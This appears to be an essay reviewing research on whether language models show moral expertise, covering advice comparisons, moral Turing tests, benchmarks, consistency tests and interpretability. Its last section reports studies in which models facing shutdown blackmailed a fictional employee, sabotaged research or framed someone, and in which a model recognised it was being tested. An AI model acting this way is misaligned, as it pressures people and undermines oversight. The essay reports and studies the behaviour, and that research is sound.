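In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) had already compared ChatGPT with professional columnists, a harder standard than first-year philosophy students. They took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with replies from ChatGPT and the columnist. People found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, more complete and more empathetic.

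In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a better-qualified opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah. He is a philosopher at New York University who writes The Ethicist, the New York Times column on readers' moral problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo a little higher than those by ordinary people. In the second, 900 people rated advice by Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from the column. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. Participants in both experiments could often tell which texts came from a machine. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which explained only part of its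 advantage.

The researchers concluded that models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Scientific American reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised skepticism about such results because the questions in The Ethicist column are so difficult. That difficulty is a good reason to doubt the raters' judgments, since people write to the column because they can't see the answer, and a stranger who reads the letter for two minutes may not see it either.

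Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, addressed two of these worries. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style, and they used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so it couldn't have learned his answers. They also recruited better-qualified raters. Besides 100 members of the public and 69 business students, they had a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom replied.

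Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7, without knowing the source. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points (0.08 standard deviations) higher than Appiah's, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other participants saw both replies and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time. The figure was 60% for the public, 56% for the academics and clergy, and 51% for the business students. Of the three groups, only the public showed a statistically significant preference.

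Only 11 of the academics and clergy made these choices, and the margin of error on their figure runs from about 34% to 75%. They may therefore have clearly preferred Appiah, or preferred GPT-4 even more strongly. Still, with style roughly matched, people who read both judged GPT-4 to be about level with a professional. This result is more modest and more believable than Dillion and colleagues'.

Readers' attitudes also depend on what they know about the source. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that 73% preferred to get advice from a human expert when they had seen only the dilemma. After reading both pieces of advice, 53% chose Appiah's when the sources were labeled, compared with 46% when they were not.

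### Results from 2026

The latest moral Turing test, published in August 2026, used two versions of GPT-3.5, which are very weak by current standards. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from these models and from 30 people, then paid new participants for each answer whose source they identified correctly. Participants were right 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one, which was wordier and tended to repeat the question ("it is not appropriate to...").

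Garcia and colleagues then had a model rewrite the older version's answers to be shorter and include typing errors, like people's answers. Detection fell to around 60%. Participants still treated typing errors as a sign of a human author, although the errors were now equally common in the model's and people's answers.

The rewriting also removed participants' tendency to agree with the models more than with people about the most distressing dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. This fits the suspicion that models owe some of their good ratings to polished writing, but the rewriting may have removed reasons as well as words. Throughout, participants were less inclined to agree with an answer if they believed that a machine had written it. They were often wrong about this, so they could agree less with a person whose long answer seemed machine-written,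 or more with a model whose typing error made it seem human.

Models also did better on quality in other work from 2026. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared people's and three models' proposed ways out of 100 dilemmas. People's compromises won 29% of comparisons with the models' compromises, and people's attempts to reframe a dilemma won 24%. People did best on the feasibility of reframed options, at 43%.

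Most of these studies did not involve back-and-forth conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) is an exception. Participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person before deciding, while a third group received no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter. Donations were much the same in all three groups.

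### Whether lay raters can judge moral expertise

These experiments resemble Collins and Evans's game less than their names suggest. In that game, a judge asks her own questions to find a fellow member of her group. Most of the participants here read finished paragraphs on questions that somebody else had chosen. When they rated quality, they weren't trying to identify anyone. When they did look for the human, they were looking for any human, not a member of a particular group, so a typing error was a reasonable clue.

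The choice of raters may not be a weakness, though, if Priaulx and colleagues are right that nearly everyone has moral expertise. Any native speaker can judge whether a foreigner's English is fluent, even without training in grammar. On this view, the 286 ordinary adults are all experts, and they are better judges of moral talk than a few professors whose special skill is technical. Rating quality instead of membership also makes sense in ethics, because the aim is to judge well, not to sound like the average person. Allen, Varner and Zinser gave up identification to avoid penalising a machine for being better than people.

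But judges can have moral expertise without using it in a test. Everyone knows that armed robbery is wrong, so a moral expert comparing two paragraphs about it has little to judge except vocabulary. A native speaker who wanted to know how good a foreigner's English was would start a conversation. The questions people ask Appiah pose a different problem, because few adults have had to decide such things. In Collins's second physics test, the markers who knew nothing of the field gave everybody similar marks. Raters of moral advice do prefer some answers to others, but some of what they respond to is length and tone. Cheung's participants trusted the chatbots more even though they noticed the flattery, which is a reason to be careful about treating trust as a measure of good judgement.

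On balance, the use of lay raters is a less serious limitation than the lack of follow-up questions. Ordinary people are competent to judge a good deal of moral talk, and the results from the small panel of academics and clergy do not suggest that specialists would reverse the finding. But none of the raters could change the case and see whether the answer changed sensibly with it. The ratings are therefore good evidence of how well a model answers a moral question asked once, but little evidence of whether it is an interactional expert.

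### A game for hospice nurses

A proper imitation game about ethics needs human outsiders to show what failure looks like, but if every adult is a moral expert, there are no outsiders. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing a job with moral demands of its own. Hospice nursing would be a good choice because nurses there spend their days with dying people and frightened families, often face questions that most adults face only a few times, and work out much of what they think about those questions by talking with one another.

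The judges would be nurses with at least five years in a hospice. In each game a judge would exchange typed messages with two hidden players, one of them an equally experienced nurse from a different hospice and the other a pretender of one of three kinds:

- office staff who have sat in on hospice nurses' meetings for years but have never looked after a patient;
- accountants with no connection to hospices, who get a week to read whatever they like about the work;
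- a language model.

The office staff are the human baseline for learning from talk, and the accountants are the baseline for learning from reading alone. All the pretenders would get the same instruction, to answer as an experienced hospice nurse in no more than 120 words. An editor who doesn't know who wrote each reply would correct the spelling and remove headings and lists, and every reply would arrive after the same delay.

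Judges would write their own questions. They could describe a case and ask what the player would do, what she would notice first, whom she would tell and what would change her mind. For example, a daughter has begged the staff not to tell her father that he is dying, and one night he asks the nurse whether he will be home for Christmas. The judge could ask what the nurse would say to him, and what she would say to the daughter the next morning. The judge could then add that the father used to be a doctor, or that he asked the same question yesterday and cried at the answer.

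The rules would exclude questions about drug doses, which test pharmacology, as well as questions about named colleagues and tricks for making a chatbot reveal itself. Questions about the player's own past are harder to rule on. "Tell me about a patient you let down" is a good question for a nurse, but a pretender would have to invent an answer. It would be best to ban these questions in the main series and allow them in a second one. If the model did well in the first and badly in the second, judges would be identifying it by its lack of a past, not by any lack of judgement about cases.

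At the end of each game, the judge would say which player she thinks is the nurse, how confident she is and why, and which player she would rather have looking after her mother. Suppose 200 judges play six games each, two with each kind of pretender, for a total of 400 games per kind. If about three verdicts in ten are undecided, the margin of error on the difference between two pass rates is roughly 11 percentage points. In practice it would be somewhat wider, because games with the same judge are not independent. The researchers should decide in advance what they will conclude from each possible result. The pass rates in this table are invented.

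| Accountants | Office staff | Model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 83% | Counts for interactional expertise |
| 25% | 85% | 55% | The model has learned more than the accountants did from reading, but less than the office staff did from talk |
| 25% | 85% | 28% | Counts against it, if the judges' reasons concern the substance of the answers |
| 80% | 85% | 83% | None, because the game is too easy |

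The judges' reasons matter in the third row because a judge may identify the model by its tidy sentences, as many of Aharoni and colleagues' participants seem to have done, and that would reveal little about its grasp of the work. But a researcher who likes the model could explain away any failure this way, so nurses who don't know the results should sort the reasons into those about style and those about substance. For example, "No nurse would wake the daughter for that" is about substance.

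A high score would show only that the model talks as hospice nurses do, and nurses may share some bad habits. That is why the test includes the question about the judge's mother. Suppose that tired nurses tend to change the subject when the father asks about Christmas, while the model, even when posing as a nurse, always asks him what he has been thinking. Judges might identify the model nearly every time and still want it for their mothers. The model would then fail by the rule in the table, and the researchers would have to report that it imitated nurses poorly but that the nurses preferred its judgement to their own.

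## Tests of the moral reasoning behind the answers

A nurse who preferred the model's answer would still not know how the model had arrived at it. The model might have inferred what the dying man was really asking, or it might have produced something like an average of a hundred accounts of similar conversations. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* for telling these possibilities apart.

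### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues call a model morally competent, rather than just a good performer, if its answers are based on morally relevant considerations. They were responding to researchers who had inferred moral expertise from favourable ratings of models' advice, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. For example, a model that condemns a theft because of the harm to the victim should also be able to handle a kind of theft it has never been asked about.

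The facsimile problem, that a model may only be imitating moral reasoning, has a precedent in Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Stanford's *Moral evaluations*, lecture slides that discuss the roadmap, includes his photograph. Hans was reading tiny movements of the questioner, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. For a language model, the equivalent cues are everything people have already written about a case and any hint of what the user hopes to hear.

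Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar cases designed to make an imitator go wrong. The Stanford slides compare these tests to two chess positions that look nearly identical but have opposite tactical meanings because of a change to one pawn. Confirmatory tests check for positive signs of competence by changing one detail at a time to see whether the answer changes only when the detail matters morally.

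One of the roadmap's adversarial items involves an artificial insemination that makes a man half-brother to his own child. In one possible full version, a husband is infertile, and the couple would like a child who is related to him. His father offers to donate sperm through a clinic, and all three adults agree after counselling. The tester could ask whether this is wrong and then vary the case.

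| Change to the case | What should happen to the answer |
|---|---|
| The appointment is on a Tuesday instead of a Monday | Nothing |
| The question offers multiple-choice answers | Nothing |
| The wife and her father-in-law conceive the child by having sex, and hide this from her husband | It should condemn the deception and betrayal |
| The father-in-law owns the couple's house, and the wife is afraid to refuse him | It should give her agreement much less weight |

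A model that only recognised the pattern of a wife, her father-in-law and a baby would probably condemn the sperm donation as incest. But nobody in the original case has sex with a relative or deceives anyone, and the genetic parents are not related by blood. The relevant moral questions are what to tell the child and whether the wife feels free to say no. A model that is merely fluent should fail the item while it is new and pass it once enough people have discussed it, which is now possible because it has appeared in *Nature*. Some people would also recoil from the donation and struggle to say why, so testers would need to know how many before treating a model's failure as a sign of imitation.

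The table includes the change to multiple choice because Haas and colleagues report a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed. May doesn't believe current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

### Finding what matters in a cluttered case

Few published evaluations come close to those proposed in the roadmap. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested models' verdicts, and only 33 also prompted models for reasons. Three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Only one required the model to pick the morally relevant details out of a raw stream of information. In a test case such as "Tom steals medicine to save his daughter", the writer has already picked out the two relevant details, and the model only has to weigh them.

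In their first experiment, Kilov, Lazar and others took 12 vignettes from earlier research and collected answers from six models and 22 members of the public, keeping only the best human answer to each vignette. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers on the five abilities that Kilov and colleagues count as moral competence, such as noticing which features matter and weighing them. No model's answers were rated significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five, and GPT-4o's were rated better on four.

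For the second experiment, the researchers made 12 new cases from unpublished stories about everyday life. They had GPT-4o remove the morally loaded language and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. This time they also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the answers.

Kilov and colleagues report how each model compares with the human answers as a number, β. A rater prefers the model's answer with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β), so a β of 0 means an even chance and a β of −0.35 means 41%. The table converts their results for noticing what matters into these probabilities. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from the public.

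| Model | Standard vignettes | New, cluttered vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

This is roughly what we would expect of a fluent talker, which should do well when the vignette supplies the moral vocabulary and worse when it has to find the moral question itself. But the drop was modest, and three of the six models did not fall significantly behind the public. The new cases were also both more cluttered and less familiar than the old ones, and either change could have caused the drop. Presenting the same new case with and without the clutter would have separated the two effects. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are out of date.

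People did not find the second test easy either. The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five abilities, although Kilov and colleagues had predicted they would do better. Either training in moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters, which would fit what Priaulx and colleagues say about such training, or the raters could not recognise better noticing when they saw it. In that case, their comparisons are a poor measure of the models too.

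Replacing the human raters with a language model would not solve this problem, because the rater would need the ability that the test is meant to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is correct. The tester asks a model to list the morally relevant features of a case, makes a change that should not matter, and checks whether the list stays the same. However, a model that always listed the same wrong features would pass, so the method can show that a model identifies features inconsistently but not that it identifies the right ones.

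### Marking answers against philosophers' rubrics

Another solution is to have experts write down in advance what a good answer should contain. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a rubric of weighted criteria for marking answers. A typical criterion is that the answer "explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected". A language model then marks each answer against each criterion. According to Scale Labs, part of the company that helped build the benchmark, models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those about reasoning logically through competing considerations.

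That is also the pattern we would expect from a fluent talker with good manners. But Lazar, who co-wrote Kilov and colleagues' study, has since taken a more favourable view of models, and in his Cosmos Institute essay he says they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low marks on MoReBench are largely due to how it tests models. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might mention, while the models had to write an answer, and a good answer to a troubled person doesn't mention everything.

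Zhu and Lazar therefore gave seven models the philosophers' task of writing a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas. The benchmark's automated judge then checked how much of the philosophers' rubric each model's version captured. The table compares the results with the marks for the same models' ordinary answers. The last four models in the table are small.

| Model | Philosophers' rubric captured by the model's rubric | Mark for the model's ordinary answer |
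|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three large models can list far more of the relevant considerations than they include in their ordinary answers. This is good evidence against the claim that models miss what philosophers notice, at least when a dilemma is neatly written. But the small models did almost as well, and LLaMA 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have the moral knowledge and can apply it to a case. Fluency alone may also be enough to score over 80% on this task, because many criteria would suit almost any dilemma. A useful control would mark each model's rubric against the philosophers' rubric for a different case. If the model's rubric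 still scored 60% or 70%, most of the original score would come from generic advice.

Some of Zhu and Lazar's other results suggest that generic advice matters. They found 2.26 times as many points unique to the models' rubrics as points unique to the philosophers'. But nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. Examples include presenting both sides fairly, connecting the reasoning to the conclusion and suggesting practical steps. The philosophers more often added specific consequences, such as the effect on someone's career or on an institution. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' additions may not count as substantive moral considerations.

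They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rule that a criterion should be general enough for most good answers to meet it. Some required two things at once, or added a demanding phrase such as "suitable and humane". After GPT-5.4 rewrote these criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked them, the average mark for 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, but broader criteria are also easier to meet with a vague answer. The tiny Gemma 3 4B now scored 89.0%, just behind GPT-5.4 at 89.9%. Because the revised benchmark barely separates the models, it is little use for distinguishing understanding from fluency.

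RIET Lab, which tested twelve leading models on applying a moral principle to a case, likewise attributes a large share of the models' low scores to the output format and the framing of the task. Nobody knows what people would score on MoReBench, because Chiu and colleagues' philosophers wrote the rubrics but did not take the test. Zhu and Lazar point out that without a human score, we can't say whether 60% is better or worse than a person's score would be.

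### Details that should and should not matter

The smallest model in the table, LLaMA 3.2 3B, also took part in an experiment on distraction, with much worse results. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question that followed. A model might read about a foul smell and then, "later", have to choose between helping the victim of a hit-and-run and ignoring him. The researchers measured how likely the model was to choose the action that kept a moral rule:

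probability of keeping the rule = p(keep) ÷ (p(keep) + p(break))

When given an unpleasant story, LLaMA 3.2 3B became over 30 percentage points less likely to keep the rule, even though the right choice was obvious. The same model could list over 80% of the considerations philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma, yet a story about a bad smell made it much more likely to leave an injured man in the road. A model can therefore score highly on listing considerations and still have very poor judgement.

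The 30-point drop occurred in LLaMA 3.2 3B, one of three very small models that Shaw and colleagues tested, and doesn't generalise to all language models. The stories affected the one large model tested, GPT-4.1, much less consistently, and on two of the three sets of questions, unpleasant stories made no significant difference to its judgements. Most of the drop in LLaMA 3.2 3B also seems to have come from adding any story at all, because neutral and pleasant stories lowered its score too. The stories averaged 941 characters, and the added length alone may have made this model worse at answering the question.

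Mood does seem to have had some influence, since unpleasant stories generally made the small models harsher about other people's conduct and pleasant ones made them kinder. A fluent talker should show this effect, because a gloomy opening usually leads to a gloomy continuation. People may show it too. In the psychological experiments that inspired the study, they were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Critics dispute some of this research, but if it is right, sensitivity to mood is a fault that models share with ethically competent people, so finding it in a model can't show whether the model is imitating or understanding.

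It is just as important for a judgement to change when something relevant changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which one option, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, broke a moral rule. They altered the dilemmas by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or turning strangers into the decision-maker's family. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to favour breaking the rule.

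Sauter and Schirmer put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, who also became readier to break the rule. They responded most to family ties (12 points), then to vivid suffering (11) and least to stated benefits (8). Most of the models responded most to stated benefits. If models simply reproduced ordinary people's reactions, we would expect the same order. They may instead have learned from how people argue about dilemmas in writing, where it is easier to defend breaking a rule by pointing to the lives saved than by saying that the hostage is one's sister. That would still be fluency, but in written argument more than in everyday talk.

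The order can't show who reasons better, because philosophers disagree about how much family ties should count. Vivid suffering is also an odd test of relevance, since the hostages were presumably terrified whether or not the dilemma mentioned their screams. The study does show that models respond to details many people consider relevant, which a system that matched each dilemma to a stock answer would not do.

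### Whether the answers are consistent with one another

Philosophers' disagreements matter less if a test checks only whether a model's answers are consistent. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the options' labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change the moral judgements of the models of the time. Two studies from late 2026 found similar problems in newer models.

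*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant had to decide whether to stop a leak without waiting for approval. In another, a support agent had to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent at a financial company had to decide whether to tell a customer how the company used his data or just send him a link. Each case had five wordings and five levels of seriousness, and each model faced every combination 100 times.

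The study scores four properties. Stability means that rewording the case doesn't change the decision. Monotonicity means that as the stakes rise, the decision moves in one direction and doesn't swing back and forth. Pareto viability means that the model takes an option once everyone affected prefers it and everyone in authority permits it. Decisiveness means that the model doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin, and the formula for it is

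D = 1 − 4 × the average of p(1 − p)

where p is the share of runs in which the model acts, and the average is over the five levels of seriousness. If p is 0.5 at every level, D is 0, and if p is always 0.9, D is 0.64. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four properties (multiply them and take the fourth root), so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero.

No model averaged more than 0.75. In the worst case, rewording a scenario caused a 99-percentage-point change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted, and eight of the nine models had at least one scenario in which the change exceeded 50 points. The models did much better on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, responded sensibly to the cost, which is the fact that matters most. It recommended upgrading 96% of the time when the upgrade cost next to nothing and 2% of the time when it would have taken half the customer's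 pension.

A system that is only fluent should give unstable answers because it responds to wording, so the low stability scores count against the models. But a high score would be only weak evidence in a model's favor. Llama 3.3, an older model, scored a perfect 1.00 on the chemical leak, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.54. According to the study, several of the high scorers deferred to the engineer however serious the leak was, then adjusted correctly when extra information settled the matter. A short computer program could do the same. The study acknowledges this limitation and treats the four properties as a minimum for any system that people hope to align with human values.

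Nobody gave the three scenarios to people. Running a model a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. Someone who was almost evenly torn could choose one side every time after reading one version and the other side every time after reading another, so a 99-point swing caused by a change in wording doesn't necessarily distinguish a model from a person. Decisiveness is also a questionable requirement when little is at stake. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 for decisiveness in the case about the customer's data, where a competent person might reasonably choose either option.

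Another test of consistency is whether a model's judgements fit into a ranking. Suppose an army must choose among three targets. Striking the first will force civilians to watch soldiers die, striking the second will destroy an ally's tank, and striking the third will destroy a temple. If a model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, it can't be ranking them by how wrong each is. Judgements without such circles are called transitive.

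Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models made circular choices, such as judging A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into types such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For every pair of principles, they asked which of two short descriptions of a violation was morally worse. They did this at six levels of severity and with the descriptions in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. They read the probability of each model answering "1" or "2" directly, so they didn't have to ask each question repeatedly.

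They applied three standards. The weakest requires a ranking of the seven principles that the model follows at least half the time on every pair. The strict standard raises this to nine times in ten. The mixture standard allows a model to use several rankings, as long as none is circular. If a model always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, every ranking it uses must put A above C, so it must always judge A worse than C too. A model that did so only half the time would pass the weakest standard but fail the mixture standard.

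| Model | Weakest standard | Strict standard | Mixture standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The 60% success rate on the weakest standard is well above chance. There are 2²¹ ways to decide 21 pairs, about 2.1 million, and only 5,040 of them correspond to a ranking. A system that decided each pair by tossing a coin would therefore pass about once in 400 sets. But when Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two descriptions, the model's ranking changed, or a ranking appeared or disappeared, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok moved physical harm from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second least bad.

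Averaging concealed this, because when the researchers pooled each model's choices across all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at or near the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Many studies of models' values report such averages, which may not describe any judgement the model makes.

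A fluent talker could pass the transitivity test by giving each description a badness score, perhaps based on how strong the words were, and always choosing the higher one. Wasson and colleagues therefore say that transitivity is necessary for weighing moral values but not sufficient. Failing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems. The two descriptions in each pair were about equally severe, so many choices were close, and the models had to answer immediately with their reasoning switched off. A person who had to answer "1" or "2" immediately might do no better.

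Wasson and colleagues cite a study that found people's moral judgements were transitive. But researchers have to estimate a person's choice probabilities from repeated trials, and they commonly pool responses, the same practice that made the models look consistent. People's moral judgements also shift with the order in which they read the cases. Haas and colleagues think that a model with users all over the world should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments rather than a single ranking, which is why Wasson and colleagues included the mixture standard.

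### Looking inside the models

All these tests infer a model's reasoning from its answers, but researchers can also examine the numbers, called activations, that a model computes as it reads. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 openly available models. They collected about 200 short scenarios for each of the five main concerns in moral foundations theory. To find a model's "direction" for loyalty, they averaged its activations for the loyalty scenarios and subtracted the average for other scenarios:

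direction = average activation (loyalty) − average activation (others)

They then had each model read Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and measured how far its activations pointed in each direction. All five directions helped pick out the right posts in all seven models that had only been pretrained. The effect was sometimes weak. The researchers claim only that a post about the concern scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Post-training made some directions more distinct and others less so, but it didn't create them.

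This is relevant to Collins's view that developers socialise a model retrospectively. Whatever post-training adds, the models had already learned from text alone to distinguish loyalty from fairness, and both from convention. The researchers also found finer distinctions, such as separate components for physical suffering and emotional distress in one Llama model.

They also tested whether the directions affect what a model says. When they added the loyalty direction to a model's activations, it rated loyalty as more important on a moral questionnaire, and when they subtracted it, the rating fell. For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the change in rating was roughly proportional to the amount added or subtracted. Sauter and Schirmer similarly found a direction that made models more or less sensitive to the context of a dilemma.

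These experiments rule out a fluent talker that merely stores strings of words, with no organised concepts behind them, but not a more capable one. As with circuits that track emotions, a model needs these directions to predict text well, so a system that knows only how people talk should have them too. Amplifying a direction may change the answers only because it makes the model focus on the topic the questionnaire asks about. Brain scans of people also show distinguishable patterns for different moral concerns, but nobody would conclude from a scan that someone judges well.

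A more demanding experiment would look for a direction that tracks betrayal rather than just the vocabulary of betrayal. Researchers could find the direction using stories that call the act a betrayal, then test it on stories that never use such words, such as one in which a man tells his brother's creditors where his brother will be on Friday. They could also test it on text that mentions loyalty when none is at stake, such as an advertisement for a supermarket loyalty card. If the direction responded to the story but not to the advertisement, they could suppress it and ask the model whether the man had done wrong. If the model then answered that he had not, but still answered that a robbery was wrong, its original verdict on the man would have relied on a concept of betrayal.

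## Whether skill in moral talk carries over to conduct

Collins and Evans hold that nobody learns to carry out a practice through conversation. In tennis, this is because someone who has only talked about the game hasn't trained their arm. But a language model that works as an agent acts by writing. It sends emails and deletes files by producing text, just as it gives advice, so if its conduct is worse than its advice, a lack of physical training can't be the reason.

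Suppose a model arranges meetings for a small firm. From the firm's email it learns that an employee, Nadia, has chemotherapy on Thursdays and has told only her manager. An important client writes to ask why Nadia keeps refusing Thursdays, and the quickest way to satisfy him is to give the reason. If the model gives it, it may have failed to notice that the information was private, which would be a lack of moral perception. It may have noticed but given more weight to finishing the job, which would be a lack of motivation. Or it may be able to keep secrets but, because its training was too narrow, do so only when it chats with a user and not when it handles email. More varied training might be enough to fix that.

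### Learning to act by giving advice

The best evidence that moral talk can improve a model's conduct comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In 2025 it reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model assigned to serve American interests reads that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. One of these identified the moral problem in its reasoning. It wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because the stakes were high.

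Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of preventing this. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to temptation in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

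| Further training | Tokens | Gave in to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Turning down similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Turning them down while discussing the ethics | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma. One user protects a power grid against hackers. Staff must approve any automatic defence that might affect more than 10% of the network, but attacks now move faster than staff can respond, and he asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to choose a number. It says engineers, executives and perhaps regulators should decide, and it asks why an automatic response in 2019 cut off 47,000 customers.

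Claude wrote these conversations, guided by its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. In the last step, it rewrote each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the trained model gave in 19% of the time, hardly less often than a model with no extra training. The improvement therefore depended on the quality of the advice, not just on discussing dilemmas.

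Practice at turning down temptation helped only a little, while talking about other people's choices almost eliminated the misbehaviour, which is the reverse of what we would expect from tennis. Practice also worked well, however, once the examples included reasons. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can be more effective than demonstrating good behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Hills would say that a learner who can apply a reason to a new case has gained some moral understanding.

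A model could also do well by learning to recognise this kind of trap, so Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit to look for misbehaviour in other situations. Training on similar temptations did not improve the audit results, even with 85 million tokens, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on artificial temptations, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

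Kutasov and colleagues blame the original blackmail mostly on narrow training. Nearly all of Claude's earlier training in avoiding harm used chats in which the model had no tools, such as one for sending email. When they added descriptions of tools to some of these chats, the model improved faster on the temptations, although it never needed the tools. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one scenario when the AI wasn't named Claude. A person's honesty shouldn't depend on their name, so this is good evidence that the model had learned how a particular character behaves in particular settings.

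### How far the advice result extends

The training advice overlapped in subject with the blackmail test. To create the advice, Anthropic started from a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. The user who protects the power grid, for example, is asking how much a machine should do without human approval. The model therefore applied a lesson from giving advice to its own actions, but that lesson was largely about respecting oversight. It would be useful to train another copy on equally careful advice about lending money to a brother or caring for a difficult parent. If blackmail fell as much, moral skill in general would have carried over.

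The model may also have learned to suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4 was pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it can't have read about the scenario, but it might still have found the story suspicious. Suspicion of this kind was a problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests but, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, had realised when it was being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness. Researchers could use the same method to test whether a model trained on advice still behaves well when it believes the situation is real.

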